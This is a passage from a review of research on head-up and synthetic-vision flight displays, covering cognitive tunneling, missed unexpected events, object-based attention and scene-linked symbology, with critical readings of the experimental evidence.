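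Long takes this seriously as a warning about simulators, where a computer draws both the symbols and the scene. The two look alike, so pilots may find them harder to separate than in a real aircraft. But the details of the flight test are proprietary, and it is unclear how much the crews expected a blocked runway. The pilots in the two seats may also have had different duties. During an approach, one pilot often watches the instruments while the other watches outside, which would make the first pilot slower to see the runway regardless of the display.

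### Traffic in cruise flight

Much of this research deals with landing. Wickens and Ververs (1998), in *Allocation of Attention With Head-Up Displays*, studied cruise flight, when pilots of small aircraft often have to spot other traffic themselves. They found no earlier experiment on whether HUDs affect this.

In their first experiment, 20 pilots flew a simple simulation on a computer monitor. They followed commands to change heading, speed or altitude, and pressed a button when they saw another aircraft ahead. They noticed the aircraft in 2.9 seconds with the symbols head-up and 3.5 seconds with them head-down. But they responded more slowly to the commands and flew less accurately with the symbols head-up, probably because those symbols contrasted poorly with the background. The head-up symbols differed in brightness from the sky or ground by a factor of 1.6 at most, while the head-down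 symbols were at least 80 times as bright as their black background.

The second experiment fixed this by giving both displays a contrast of about 2 to 1, and used a large, detailed outside scene. Twenty-four pilots watched for hovering helicopters. With the HUD, they noticed the helicopters 0.66 seconds sooner and responded to the commands 0.71 seconds sooner. They flew equally accurately with either display. The panel was 65 centimeters away and the scene about 3 meters away, so some of the HUD's advantage may have come from not having to refocus.

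Wickens and Ververs also varied the amount of information on the display. Adding readings that the pilots didn't need slowed their responses to both the helicopters and the commands. This happened whether the display was head-up or head-down, which suggests that the extra readings take up attention as well as obscure the view.

Pilots were not significantly slower to spot helicopters with the unneeded readings dimmed than with no extra readings at all. Wickens and Ververs conclude that dimming entirely removed clutter's harmful effect on spotting traffic. That conclusion is too strong to draw from a nonsignificant difference with 24 pilots, although dimming probably helped. Dimming did not restore the pilots' speed in responding to commands.

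The pilots in this experiment expected the helicopters. Each pilot saw about 40, roughly one a minute, always in the area behind the symbols. A pilot on a real flight may go for hours without meeting an aircraft on a collision course. The experiment is good evidence that a HUD helps pilots who are actively searching for traffic, but it didn't test pilots who had stopped expecting any.

### Pooled results

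Fadden, Wickens and Ververs (2000), in *Costs and Benefits of Head up Displays*, combined all the studies they could find that presented equivalent information on head-up displays (HUDs) and head-down displays. The HUD was better for most tasks, but not for staying on the intended path in cruise flight or for detecting entirely unexpected events during final approach. HUDs with conformal symbols had an advantage over HUDs without them.

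Pilots may be especially prone to tunneling on final approach, when they need accurate guidance and have little time. The finding may instead reflect where researchers staged their surprises. Wickens and Ververs tested cruise flight with frequent, expected traffic, whereas the runway experiments used a jet that pilots had no reason to expect. These results therefore don't rule out that a HUD makes pilots more likely to miss unexpected traffic in cruise.

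Hooey and colleagues used the pooled simulator data described earlier to estimate how much more often pilots miss events when flying with a HUD. Six of the studies allowed a comparison of flying with and without one. The confidence intervals below are approximations based on the test statistics that Hooey and colleagues report.

| Location of unexpected event | Missed with HUD | Missed without HUD | Difference (percentage points) | Approximate 95% interval |
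|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the aircraft | 36% | 27% | +9 | +1 to +17 |
| Inside the cockpit | 46% | 51% | −5 | −20 to +10 |
| All events | 39% | 31% | +8 | 0 to +16 |

Of every 100 pilots who meet an unexpected event outside the aircraft, 27 would miss it without a HUD and about 36 would miss it with one. Removing the HUD would therefore not prevent most of the misses, and pilots would lose its benefits for flying and for finding expected traffic.

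The figures suggest that a HUD makes pilots miss more events outside and fewer in the cockpit. This reversal is plausible but unproven, because the two effects do not differ significantly from each other (p is about 0.12). The intervals are also too narrow, because they were calculated as if every observation were independent, when many came from the same study.

The table mixes complete surprises with rare events that pilots had met before, and Hooey and colleagues do not give separate HUD figures for the two. If Fadden and colleagues are right that the HUD's disadvantage applies only to entirely unexpected events, then the 9-point average would understate that disadvantage for a first surprise. Many of the studies in the wider dataset tested pilots flying alone. In an airliner, a second pilot might see an event that the first one misses.

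The evidence that HUDs help pilots detect expected events is stronger than the evidence that they hinder detection of unexpected ones. Experimenters can stage an expected event dozens of times for each pilot, and they have found the benefit for warnings, commands and traffic. Most experiments on unexpected events get only one observation per pilot. Matched experiments and pooled data both suggest that HUDs hinder detection of these events, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and the main result from real flight contradicts it.

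Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) looked beyond cockpits in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Cost and Benefits of Overlay versus Separate*, comparing displays that place information over another view, including head-mounted displays, with separate displays such as tablets. They used 82 effect sizes from 17 studies. Overlays made responses faster without reducing accuracy when people had to combine the two sources of information, but people who had to concentrate on one source were more accurate with separate displays.

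This is what the proximity compatibility principle predicts. The principle also helps explain why Long's pilots flew a better path with a runway outline on the runway but held their airspeed less well. However, noticing an unexpected event doesn't fit either kind of task, because a pilot who isn't looking for a jet is neither trying to combine it with the flight symbols nor concentrating on it. Warden and colleagues' results support using overlays for planned work, but they don't show whether people will notice something unplanned.

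### Alerts inside the cockpit

A HUD brings some instrument readings closer to the outside view but leaves the rest of the panel where it was. Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Pilots’ Reactions to Different Types of Alerts When Using Head-Up Displays*, tested how this affects responses to alerts. Twelve experienced Airbus A320 captains faced a wind-shear warning at 300 feet, an engine fire, and a nose wheel that would not extend in a full-motion simulator. They flew each emergency once with a HUD and once with the usual panel.

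| Alert | Response time with HUD | Response time with panel | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind shear | 3.56 s | 3.61 s | No |
| Engine fire | 3.98 s | 3.57 s | Yes |
| Landing gear fault | 5.42 s | 4.69 s | Yes |

Zheng and colleagues attribute the pattern to where the alerts appear. The most urgent warnings, such as wind shear, appear on the HUD itself. The HUD has only one color, so it can't show them in red, but flashing or highlighted symbols and a spoken warning seem to compensate. For the other two alerts, pilots had to turn their heads toward displays elsewhere in the cockpit. The engine fire also set off a bell and a spoken alert, so sound did not fully remove the delay.

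Pilots again flew more accurately with the HUD. After the wind-shear warning, their pitch was off by an average of 2.67 degrees with the HUD and 3.37 degrees with the panel. With one engine on fire, their descent angle was off by an average of 1.22 degrees with the HUD and 1.89 degrees with the panel. They also rated their workload lower with the HUD during the engine fire, when they had to fly by hand. In the other two emergencies, the difference in workload was not significant.

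These results come from a flawed design, in which all the pilots used the panel in the morning and the HUD in the afternoon. They had already met each emergency when they flew with the HUD, which should have made them faster, but they may also have been more tired. The analysis also treated the morning and afternoon flights as if they came from different pilots, so it did not use the fact that each pilot flew both. The significant delays (p = 0.035 and 0.042) need to be confirmed in a study that balances the order of the displays.

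Even if the delays are real, they may have little to do with tunneling. Looking down at a panel takes more effort when the pilot's eyes are on a HUD, and that alone could add half a second. The delays also don't show that pilots miss more alerts with a HUD. Zheng and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hofer and others in which 12 pilots using a HUD missed 9 of 36 alerts during approach and landing, but they give no figure for the same alerts without one. In the pooled data, pilots missed slightly fewer cockpit events with a HUD, but the difference was not significant.

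### Helmet-mounted displays

Military pilots often wear the display on their helmets, so the symbols move with their heads. They can then aim a sensor or weapon by looking at a target. In the experiment by Van der Burg and colleagues, aiming this way made pilots more likely to move the stick in the wrong direction, as described earlier. The experiment also included a failure meant to be hard to notice. One minute into each run, the aircraft began to roll steadily to one side, slowly enough that a pilot in a real aircraft would probably not feel it.

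When pilots had no aiming task, they let the aircraft roll by an average of 11.4 degrees before they corrected it. When they had to keep a target inside a small circle, the roll averaged 17.9 degrees. With a large circle it averaged 14.3 degrees, which was not significantly different from either of the others. Six of the 18 pilots moved the stick the wrong way at least once during this phase without the aiming task, compared with 11 with the large circle and 14 with the small one.

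The failure occurred at the same time in all six of a pilot's runs, and only its direction changed unpredictably, so it could fully surprise the pilot at most once. The pilots also had no outside scene to watch, and the experiment did not compare the display with a head-down one. It therefore measures how much the aiming task impairs performance, not how much putting symbols in front of the pilot's eyes does. For a pilot who has to aim while flying, the impairment from aiming may matter more than where the symbols are.

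Adding about 54 irrelevant crosses to the display had no measurable effect on either task, although the pilots found them irritating. This seems to conflict with Wickens and Ververs's finding that clutter impaired performance, but the tasks differed. Van der Burg and colleagues point out that their target moved differently from the crosses around it, which made it easy to follow. The pilots also knew from the start which symbol to track, whereas those in the cruise experiment had to find a helicopter that had just appeared.

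## Why can people look straight at something and still miss it?

A pilot viewing the runway through the symbols of a head-up display (HUD) may look straight at a jet there and still miss it. Whether this should be possible depends on how attention selects what to process, for which psychologists have two main theories.

In space-based theories, attention works like a spotlight that covers one region of the visual field and improves the processing of whatever is inside it. If so, overlaying symbols on a pilot's view of the runway should help the pilot take in both, because one spotlight covers them. In object-based theories, the visual system first sorts a scene into objects or groups, using cues such as shared color or motion, and attention then goes to one group at a time. The symbols on a head-up display (HUD) usually share a color, and most of them stay still while the world moves behind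 them. They would therefore form one group and the world another, and the two would compete for attention even where they overlap.

### Evidence that attention selects objects

In 1975, Ulric Neisser and Robert Becklen superimposed films of a hand-slapping game and a ball-passing game. People could follow either game without much trouble, but they rarely noticed odd events in the other, such as the hand-slapping players stopping to shake hands. Both games filled the same part of the screen, so attention directed at the area of one would also have covered the other.

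The gorilla experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris grew out of this work. Its 192 observers counted passes by a team in white or a team in black, and either the gorilla or a woman with an umbrella appeared unexpectedly. Some observers watched superimposed, transparent films, and others watched an ordinary recording of everyone together. Overall, 46% missed the unexpected visitor. The figure was 58% with the superimposed films and 33% with the ordinary recording, so people can miss things even when nothing is transparent. Observers noticed the black gorilla more often when counting the black team's passes (58%) than the white team's (27%), which suggests that people watching the white team were ignoring dark figures as a group. Daniel Memmert later tracked viewers' eyes and found that those who missed the gorilla had looked at it for about a second on average, as long as those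 who noticed it.

*Towards the Integration of Perceptual Organization and Visual Attention* (Jarmasz, 2001) reviews simpler tests. In 1984, John Duncan showed people a small box with a line drawn through it and asked them to report two features. They were more accurate when both features belonged to the same object than when one belonged to the box and the other to the line. Jon Driver and Gordon Baylis (1989) revisited the finding that letters interfere more with a central letter when they are closer to it. When the outer letters moved with the central one and the nearer letters stood still, the outer letters interfered more than the nearer ones.

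Jarmasz regards the two theories as complementary. He points out that researchers have no agreed test for what counts as an object, which makes the object-based theory hard to refute. One HUD he illustrates has 13 elements, and it isn't obvious that a pilot would see them as a single group.

### The cost of switching between symbols and scene

*Attentional Limitations with Head-Up Displays* (McCann, Foyle and Johnston, 1993) measured how long it takes to switch attention between a head-up display (HUD) and the world. Twenty students watched a simulated night approach in which a stationary blue HUD lay over a moving yellow runway. The letters "IFR" or "VFR" appeared on either the HUD or the runway. "IFR" meant that the target would be on the HUD, and "VFR" meant that it would be on the runway. A quarter of a second later, shapes appeared in both places, and the student pressed one key if the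 target was a stop sign and another if it was a diamond.

Students were slower when the letters and the target were in different places. Switching from the HUD to the runway slowed them by 148 milliseconds, and switching from the runway to the HUD slowed them by 63.

The experiment also tested whether students ignored the group they weren't using. Each group of shapes contained a stop sign or a diamond, so the shape in the unused group could correspond to the wrong key. When students stayed with one group throughout, a conflicting shape in the other barely affected their speed. When they had to switch, a conflicting shape in the group they had just left slowed them by 33 milliseconds. The difference between these effects fell just short of significance for response times (p < 0.06) but was significant for errors (p < 0.05).

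These results fit the object-based theory, but they don't rule out the spotlight theory. The runway shapes were directly below the HUD shapes, so switching groups also meant moving attention to another region. In his doctoral thesis, *Objects, Pilots, and the Act of Attending*, Jarmasz (2003) adds that letters appearing suddenly draw attention to their own location within about 100 milliseconds, while acting on their meaning can take 300 milliseconds or more. When the letters appear in one place but refer to another, people should be slower whether or not they see two groups.

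The extra time needed to switch attention is also far too short to explain the delays in the runway experiments. The 2.4-second delay in the 1980 experiment is 16 times the extra time needed to switch from the HUD to the runway. McCann and colleagues expected switching to take longer in a real cockpit, because their students knew that half the trials would require a switch and knew when it would come. A pilot who doesn't expect a jet has no such warning. Most of a delay of several seconds therefore probably passes before the pilot starts to switch.

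### Motion as a cause of grouping

A head-up display (HUD) differs from the world behind it in color, perspective and motion, and any of these could lead people to see the two as separate. In *Object-Based Attention and Cognitive Tunneling*, Jarmasz, Herdman and Johannsdottir (2005) concluded that shared motion alone is enough to form a group that attention can select, that people can choose which group to focus on, and that focusing works mainly by suppressing the other group. Jarmasz's thesis describes experiments with the same three findings.

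Eleven people watched seven identical gray dots spread over about 14 degrees of their visual field. Four dots stayed still, and three moved together around an ellipse, often passing among the others. After two to six seconds, two of the dots each turned red or green, and people judged whether the colors matched. They were about 14 milliseconds faster when both dots were still or both were moving. The distance between the dots had almost no relationship with response time, although responses should take longer at greater distances if attention travels from one dot to the other like a spotlight.

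In the next experiment, six people focused on either the still dots or the moving ones. They were roughly 80 to 100 milliseconds faster when both color changes occurred in the group they were watching. Choosing which group to watch therefore mattered much more than the grouping itself. Based on his seven experiments, Jarmasz likewise argues that what a person needs for the task shapes attention more than shared motion does.

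A third experiment added trials on which people spread their attention over the whole display. Compared with those trials, focusing on one group slowed responses to the other group by about 30 milliseconds but sped up responses to the chosen group by only about 9 milliseconds. The claim about suppression is based on this result from five people. On the trials without a focus, the same five people showed no significant advantage for dots in the same group, so the basic grouping effect is also uncertain.

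The dots are nevertheless a cleaner test than a HUD, because the two groups had the same color and overlapped in space. The results support the idea that people can see a stationary set of symbols as separate from a moving scene. But the participants were all waiting for two dots to change color, so the experiments measured slower responses, not missed events.

### Symbols near the flight path and away from it

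Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center studied a different sign of tunneling, in which doing better on one task makes people do worse on another. They had already found that an altitude readout superimposed on a simulated scene helped people hold their altitude but made them worse at following a path on the ground. The readout and the scene both appeared on an ordinary monitor, so refocusing the eyes could not explain the trade-off.

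In *Head-Up Displays*, Sanford, Foyle and colleagues (1993) moved the readout to see which theory explained the effect. Fourteen men flew a simulated aircraft through turbulence, trying to stay at 100 feet and directly above a zigzag line of small pyramids. The readout was near the path at the bottom of the screen, near the center, or in the upper left corner. Neighboring positions were 8.14 degrees apart, or about 9 cm on the screen.

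The readout improved altitude control equally in all three positions, but it made path following worse only when it was near the path. This result doesn't fit the idea that attention works like a spotlight, which predicts that the trade-off between the two tasks should be smallest when the readout is near the path. It also doesn't fit the idea that attention selects objects. If it did, the trade-off should be the same in every position, because moving the readout doesn't make it part of the world.

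Sanford and colleagues proposed that a readout far from the path forces people to scan, because they have to move their eyes to read it and then move them back. Nothing prompts them to switch when the readout lies over the path, so their attention can stay on the readout while their eyes point at the path. This explanation keeps the idea of separate groups but adds that an eye movement helps people switch from one group to the other.

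The distant readouts also had an easier background, a plain blue sky, while the near one lay over moving ground. Foyle, Dowell and Hooey (2001), in *Cognitive Tunneling in Head-Up Display (HUD) Superimposed Symbology*, removed this difference by matching the brightness of sky and ground and adding a distant position against the ground. Thirty-two men flew with green digits directly over the path, 7.71 degrees away, or 15.43 degrees away in an upper or lower corner.

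They again followed the path less accurately with the digits over it than anywhere else. Altitude error was 21 to 22 feet whether the digits were over the path, 7.71 degrees away or in the lower corner, so moving them made very little difference to altitude control. Path following was also worse with the digits over the path than with no digits at all, but the difference was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.08 two-sided).

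The advice to keep symbols at least 8 degrees from what the pilot needs to see comes from this experiment. But the Ames researchers tested no position between 0 and 7.7 degrees, so the harm could disappear anywhere in that range, and a separation of two or three degrees might be enough.

### Does distance help by forcing a scan?

Dowell, Foyle and colleagues (2002), in *The Effect of Visual Location on Cognitive Tunneling with Superimposed HUD Symbology*, reasoned that people would scan more efficiently if the readout stayed in one place instead of moving from trial to trial, as it had in the earlier experiments. They split 48 men into three groups of 16, gave each group one readout position, and compared flights with and without the readout. They expected practice to increase the benefit of the upper corner.

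| Position of readout | Path error without readout | Path error with readout | p (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the path | 55.8 ft | 58.0 ft | 0.14 |
| Lower corner, 15.43° away | 51.5 ft | 50.9 ft | 0.54 |
| Upper corner, 15.43° away | 57.7 ft | 55.2 ft | 0.13 |

The pattern matched the earlier one, and the difference in the readout's effect between positions was borderline significant (p = 0.05). But none of the individual changes was significant on a two-sided test. The largest was about 2.5 feet, while the groups differed by as much as 6 feet even without a readout. Practice did not increase the benefit of the upper corner. Relative to the variation between people, that benefit was about half as large as in the 2001 experiment.

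A second experiment raises more doubt about the scanning explanation. Dowell and colleagues placed useless digits over the path, either a constant 100 or random numbers that changed three times a second. The 16 men had no reason to read them. Their path error was 54.3 feet with the constant number and 54.0 feet with the changing ones, compared with 52.3 feet with no digits. This increase of about 2 feet was not significant (p = 0.10), but it was almost as large as the one caused by the useful readout.

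If useless digits do as much harm as useful ones, people may not be tunneling on the altitude. Bright digits might obscure the path or distract from it, and moving them away would then help even if people scanned the display the same way. Dowell and colleagues suggest that the digits hold attention even when they are irrelevant, which would still count as tunneling. Eye tracking could help separate these explanations, but none of the three studies reports eye-movement data.

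Whichever explanation is right, the results contradict the simple advice to put information where the operator is already looking. They fit better with the proximity compatibility principle, because holding an altitude and following a path are two tasks done at once, and neither requires the other's information. Similarly, when Duley and colleagues superimposed an automation display on a tracking task, people still missed automation failures.

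The benefit of distance probably has a limit. People could still look at the corner readouts by moving only their eyes, and the Ames results don't show that a conventional panel, much lower down, would be better than an overlay. In Long's runway experiment, the closest comparison, moving the symbols down 13 degrees did speed up responses to the unexpected jet.

### Scene-linked symbology

If different motion separates the symbols from the world, making them move together should reduce the competition. Scene-linked symbology does this by drawing symbols as if they were objects in the outside scene. The computer gives each symbol a fixed place in the world, then uses the aircraft's position and attitude to work out where the symbol would appear and how large it would look. For example, a gauge 15 feet high spans about 0.9 degrees from 1,000 feet away and 2.9 degrees from 300 feet. For a pilot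 approaching at 160 knots, it would grow that much in 2.6 seconds, just as a real sign would.

*Attentional Issues with Superimposed Symbology* (Foyle, McCann and Shelden, 1995) describes three kinds of symbols that move with the scene. Scene enhancements outline real objects, such as a runway. Scene augmentations add imaginary objects, such as traffic lights at a taxiway crossing. Virtual instruments show readings on imaginary billboards. The paper's proposed display for taxiing in fog has a billboard showing the aircraft's speed and location, and rows of cones marking the cleared route. These symbols require an accurate map and very precise positioning, because a symbol in the wrong place would no longer move with the scene.

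Conformal symbology overlaps with these categories. Blundell (2020) calls a symbol "truly conformal" if it overlays a real object, as a runway outline does, and "virtually conformal" if it represents something that isn't physically there, such as a path through the air.

Foyle and colleagues tested virtual instruments with the same task of holding 100 feet while following a path. Fourteen men flew with an altitude gauge fixed on the screen, with scene-linked gauges placed at intervals along the path, or with no gauge. Every type of gauge improved altitude control by about the same amount. Compared with no gauge, path following was worse with the fixed gauge, though not quite significantly (p = 0.055), and significantly better with the scene-linked gauges (p = 0.035). Digits and a clock-like dial gave similar results, so the effort of reading digits does not explain the trade-off.

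The unexpected improvement in path following might have had nothing to do with attention, because the gauges stood on the path and so also marked the route. Shelden, Foyle and McCann (1997), in *Effects of Scene-Linked Symbology on Flight Performance*, tested this with 30 men in three groups. One group saw dials with a pointer that never moved, another saw dials showing compass heading, and the third saw dials showing altitude. Only the altitude dials significantly improved path following, even though all three types marked the route equally well. The symbols apparently have to be useful for the task as well as part of the scene.

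Gauges on the path might also help because they are always close to it. Levy, Foyle and McCann (1998), in *Performance Benefits with Scene-Linked HUD Symbology*, placed the gauges on the path, 100 feet to the side, or at varying distances of 50 to 150 feet. Average path error differed by about 2 feet among the three arrangements, and all three were better than no gauge. With a fixed gauge in the middle of the screen, the error was up to 7 feet higher than with the scene-linked gauges. Gauges beside the path can't mark the route as directly, and they were about as far from the pyramids on the screen as the fixed gauge was. Shared motion is therefore the best explanation for the benefit.

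The fixed gauge again impaired path following in this experiment. Path error was higher with a fixed readout near the path than with no readout in all five Ames experiments described here that compared the two, but only two of the differences were significant on a two-sided test. The impairment is probably real but small. There is stronger evidence that scene-linked gauges are better than fixed ones.

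It is less clear how scene-linking helps. Levy and colleagues suggest that people may process the gauge and the path at the same time, or may switch between them faster. People might also merge the two tasks, judging height and sideways position together and correcting both with one stick movement. Merging them would explain why path following improved, but it would not help anyone notice a jet on the runway, which isn't part of either task.

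None of these Ames experiments included an unexpected event, and the evidence that symbols moving with the scene help is weaker when one occurs. Long could not show that his runway outline reduced the delay in responding to a jet. A University of Illinois doctoral thesis, *Conformal Flight Path Symbology for Head-Up Displays* (1998), reports that a "tunnel in the sky" led pilots to spread their attention more widely across the display. But it found little evidence that navigation symbols drawn in the air helped them divide attention between near and far, and symbols attached to the ground looked more promising. Consistent with this, pilots in the pooled simulator studies missed more of the surprising events outside when they flew with a path drawn through the air.

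## Do realistic three-dimensional flight displays hold attention too long?

Pilots using a three-dimensional display of the terrain and their route miss more unexpected hazards outside the aircraft than pilots using conventional instruments. It is much less clear that realism is the reason, because the displays differ in several ways.

A synthetic vision display shows the terrain ahead as it would look from the pilot's seat on a clear day, even in cloud or at night. A computer draws this view from a stored map and the aircraft's position. Designers usually include the path through the air mentioned earlier, which is called a flight-path tunnel or "highway in the sky". In one version, the tunnel is a row of green boxes 300 feet apart. A small symbol shows where the aircraft will be in five seconds, and the pilot steers the symbol through the boxes.

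With conventional guidance, a pilot reads heading and altitude separately, compares each with the required value and works out a correction. A tunnel display shows sideways and vertical errors in one picture, following the proximity compatibility principle for information that must be combined. It also shows bends in the path before the aircraft reaches them. Drawn terrain adds a horizon and landmarks, so pilots can judge their attitude and movement much as they would by looking outside.

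### A storm on the map

A pilot absorbed in flying through the tunnel might neglect everything else. Iani and Wickens (2007), in *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation*, tested this by interrupting 40 instrument-rated pilots, who are qualified to fly without seeing outside. Each pilot flew three curved approaches over rugged terrain in a realistic simulator of a small aircraft. Half the pilots had a tunnel, and half had the same guidance as written heading and altitude commands. Both displays showed synthetic terrain, with a small map of the route and the weather in the lower right corner.

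The first two approaches were practice. Four minutes into the third, a storm on the map changed direction too slowly for anyone to see the moment it turned. About 45 seconds later, the pilot had to choose between a short route to the runway and a longer detour. For half the pilots, the storm was severe and threatened the short route. For the rest, it was moderate and would not cross their path. Half the pilots also heard a controller's warning about a thunderstorm, which made the interruption more salient. Each of the eight groups had five pilots.

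After the flight, people who had used the tunnel reported noticing the storm's turn more often than those who had not, the opposite of what we would expect if the tunnel held attention too long.

| Guidance | Noticed the turn, map only | Noticed the turn, map and controller's call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 12 of 20 |
| Written commands | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 20 |

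The overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.02, exact test), but the reports of pilots who heard the call are hard to interpret. Iani and Wickens did not count pilots who noticed the weather only after the call, so the call should have made little difference. Yet three times as many pilots reported noticing the turn when there was a call, and some may have misremembered when they noticed it. Among pilots who had only the map, the difference of four to none still favors the tunnel but is not significant (p ≈ 0.09).

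The type of guidance did not significantly affect which route pilots chose. Three-quarters stayed on the short route when they had only the map, compared with 45% when they also heard the controller. When the storm was severe and the controller called, 8 of 10 pilots took the detour, but in that condition the controller had told them to.

Iani and Wickens also concluded that pilots with the tunnel were easier to interrupt. In the ten seconds after a severe storm turned, these pilots' path error grew by about 20 percentage points per second relative to its earlier level, compared with about 5 points for pilots with written commands. These percentages are misleading because the starting errors were so different. Over the whole approach, pilots strayed an average of 15 meters from the path with the tunnel and 203 meters without it. If the errors just before the storm turned were close to those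 averages, they grew by about 3 meters per second with the tunnel and 11 without it.

The tunnel probably helped pilots notice the storm because it made flying easier. Pilots with written commands had to keep reading them and still flew far from the path, so they had little attention to spare for the map. Iani and Wickens favor this explanation, but they also point out that the storm was only mildly surprising, since watching the weather was part of the pilots' job and the storm was displayed inside the cockpit. In the studies that had raised concern about tunnels, the event was truly surprising and visible only outside.

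In *A Comparison of Compellingness Versus Difficulty in Attentional Tunneling Effects*, Lewis (2025) varied the difficulty of a task separately from how strongly its symbols attracted attention. Participants did several tasks at once on a computer, and a rare event occurred at the end of the session. Difficulty affected how much they neglected the competing tasks more than the symbols did. Neglect was worst when the task was both difficult and visually compelling, and this combination also impaired responses to the rare event. A flight-path tunnel could therefore reduce neglect by making flying easier but also increase it by attracting attention.

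### Hazards that the display does not show

The main evidence of harm comes from Wickens and Alexander (2009), which pooled seven experiments in a realistic flight trainer with a wide view of the outside world. Wickens and Yeh (2018) summarize the results in *Display Compellingness*, a review for the US Department of Transportation. Occasionally, an unexpected hazard such as a blimp or an unmanned aircraft appeared outside but not on any of the cockpit's navigation displays. Pilots missed 52% of these hazards when flying with synthetic vision and a tunnel, and 28% when flying with conventional instruments.

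Both displays were on the panel, so pilots had to look up from either one to see the hazard. The difference in misses therefore can't come from symbols covering the outside view, as it might with a head-up display. In one of the seven experiments, researchers tracked pilots' eyes and linked the extra misses to more time spent looking at the tunnel display. Pilots apparently missed more hazards with the tunnel display because they looked outside less, but one eye-tracking study is limited evidence.

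In the larger pool of simulator studies, Wickens and colleagues also found more misses with a tunnel. As noted earlier, the miss rates for completely surprising events outside were 55% with a tunnel and 33% without. However, *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009), a conference paper on the same project, gives 26% as the rate without a tunnel. The difference is therefore either 22 or 29 percentage points. The published test statistics imply approximate 95% intervals of 6 to 38 points for the 22-point difference and 16 to 42 for the 29-point difference. This finding does not independently confirm the seven-study result, because the two pools probably share experiments.

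Tunnels on head-up displays have had mixed effects. Wickens and Yeh describe a 2001 experiment in which Fadden, Ververs and Wickens compared a head-up tunnel with conventional head-up guidance. Pilots with the tunnel detected other aircraft more accurately but took 1.3 seconds longer. They also took about 4 seconds longer to notice that the guidance did not line up with the runway, a marginally significant delay. They did better at noticing a blocked turnoff after landing, but these events were too few for the difference to be significant.

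Pilots can also miss information inside the cockpit. In an experiment published in 2000, Olmos, Wickens and Chudy found that an immersive three-dimensional view made people worse at detecting traffic shown on a separate display. In Iani and Wickens's experiment, by contrast, the storm was on a map within the display that pilots were using. Whether pilots notice something may depend on whether it is on the display they are using, rather than on whether it is inside the cockpit.

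### Can compellingness explain tunneling?

Researchers often call these displays "compelling". Wickens and Yeh define compellingness as a display property that holds attention for a long time, at the expense of other tasks and displays. They list five features that might produce it: realism, motion, color, an immersive three-dimensional view and a head-up location.

A compelling display can be useful. A good warning must attract attention quickly, and a pilot in cloud should spend a lot of time looking at the main flight display. People may also look at a display more because it gives them what they need with less effort. Yeh and colleagues found this in a 2018 experiment on taxiing in poor visibility. Captains looked at an airport map much more, and out of the window less, when the map included a moving symbol for their own aircraft. They taxied just as well, and they responded no worse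 when the symbol unexpectedly failed. But they were already looking at the map when that failure occurred there, so their response doesn't show how well they would have noticed something outside.

The definition is circular if it is meant to explain tunneling. If a display counts as compelling only when people neglect other things for it, its compellingness can't explain the neglect. Iani and Wickens recognized this problem and suggested classifying features as compelling before seeing how people behave. They did so with the tunnel, and their prediction failed. They then proposed that the tunnel's ease of use had outweighed its compellingness. This is plausible, but without a separate measure of compellingness, researchers could explain away almost any contrary result in the same way.

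Wickens and Yeh propose a rating scale modeled on the Cooper-Harper scale, which pilots use to rate aircraft handling. Pilots would rate a display while using it to fly in a simulator, preferably in comparison with a baseline display. A fair test could have one group rate several displays and a different group face an unexpected event while using them. If the ratings predicted missed events among displays that were equally easy to fly with, compellingness would explain something that workload does not. The wording would matter, because pilots who rated how hard it was to look away would be reporting their own tunneling.

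Eye tracking could provide a second measure. A scanning model can estimate how long pilots should look at a display, and any time beyond that estimate is excess attention. This fits the definition of tunneling better than total looking time does, because pilots should look more often at a useful display. But excess attention is the outcome to be explained, so researchers would still need ratings or a list of features fixed in advance to predict it.

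### Realism, guidance and apparent completeness

Synthetic vision with a tunnel differs from conventional instruments in at least three ways that could lead pilots to look outside less. It looks realistic, it provides a strong cue to steer by, and it can seem to show everything that matters. The pooled experiments changed all three at once.

The evidence on realism mostly concerns trust. Wickens and Yeh describe a simulator experiment by Beringer and Ball (2004) in which pilots with higher-resolution weather images flew longer into bad weather. The images could be 12 minutes old, long enough for a storm moving at 30 knots to travel 6 nautical miles. In a 2001 experiment outside aviation, Yeh and Wickens found that people relied more on automated warnings of danger when the simulated terrain looked more realistic, even though the warnings were not fully reliable. These results suggest that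 realism can make people trust a display too much, but they don't show that it keeps people from looking away. Iani and Wickens's experiment didn't test the effect of realism, because both groups had the same realistic terrain.

More direct evidence about guidance comes from *Comparing Tunnel-In-The-Sky Display on HDD and HUD* (Funabiki, Iijima and Tsuda, 2009), in which six pilots followed a curved tunnel in a simulator while watching for other aircraft. The normal panel display covered 70 degrees of the view ahead. A larger version magnified the picture but covered only 36 degrees. With the larger version, pilots stayed closer to the path but took longer to spot other aircraft. A head-up tunnel that also covered 36 degrees had the same effects. Both panel displays used the same symbols in the same part of the cockpit, so realism and head-up location can't explain the difference between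 them.

Funabiki and colleagues think the narrower view hid too much of the tunnel. When pilots can see its walls, they can drift around inside the 100-meter-wide tunnel and ignore small errors. When they can't, they have to follow a marker that shows exactly where the aircraft should be, which takes more attention. In a second experiment without the marker, three of four pilots followed the path less accurately with the larger display. This suggests pilots had flown precisely because of the marker, but the reversal was not statistically significant, and the experiment included no traffic to detect. A smaller head-up tunnel that covered the full 70 degrees also delayed traffic detection compared with the normal panel, so the narrow view is not the whole explanation.

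Funabiki and colleagues say a pilot's attention is "occupied" when a display takes a lot of work to use, and "captured" when the pilot becomes absorbed in flying without realizing it. They saw clear signs of occupation but not of capture. A pilot may fail to see another aircraft in either case, but training pilots to scan better should help more with capture, while occupation calls for a display that takes less work to use.

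Pilots might also look outside less because the display seems complete. Synthetic terrain resembles the view through the window, so looking outside may seem redundant. But a stored map of the terrain does not include a passing blimp. A pilot who overlooked this would expect to see little new outside, and given that mistaken belief, it would make sense to look there less. Wickens and Yeh emphasize that the extra misses occur only for outside events that the panel doesn't also show. This fits the explanation, but a pilot who was busy following a guidance marker would miss the same events.

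Pilots in the larger pool missed far fewer outside events after their first surprise. If that surprise corrected a mistaken belief that the display was complete, this would partly explain the drop. Wickens and Yeh cite no experiment that measured this belief directly. Their brief search of pilots' incident reports found only a few cases of overreliance on portable displays. In one, a pilot admitted to blindly following the graphic display instead of checking the chart for the direction of a turn.

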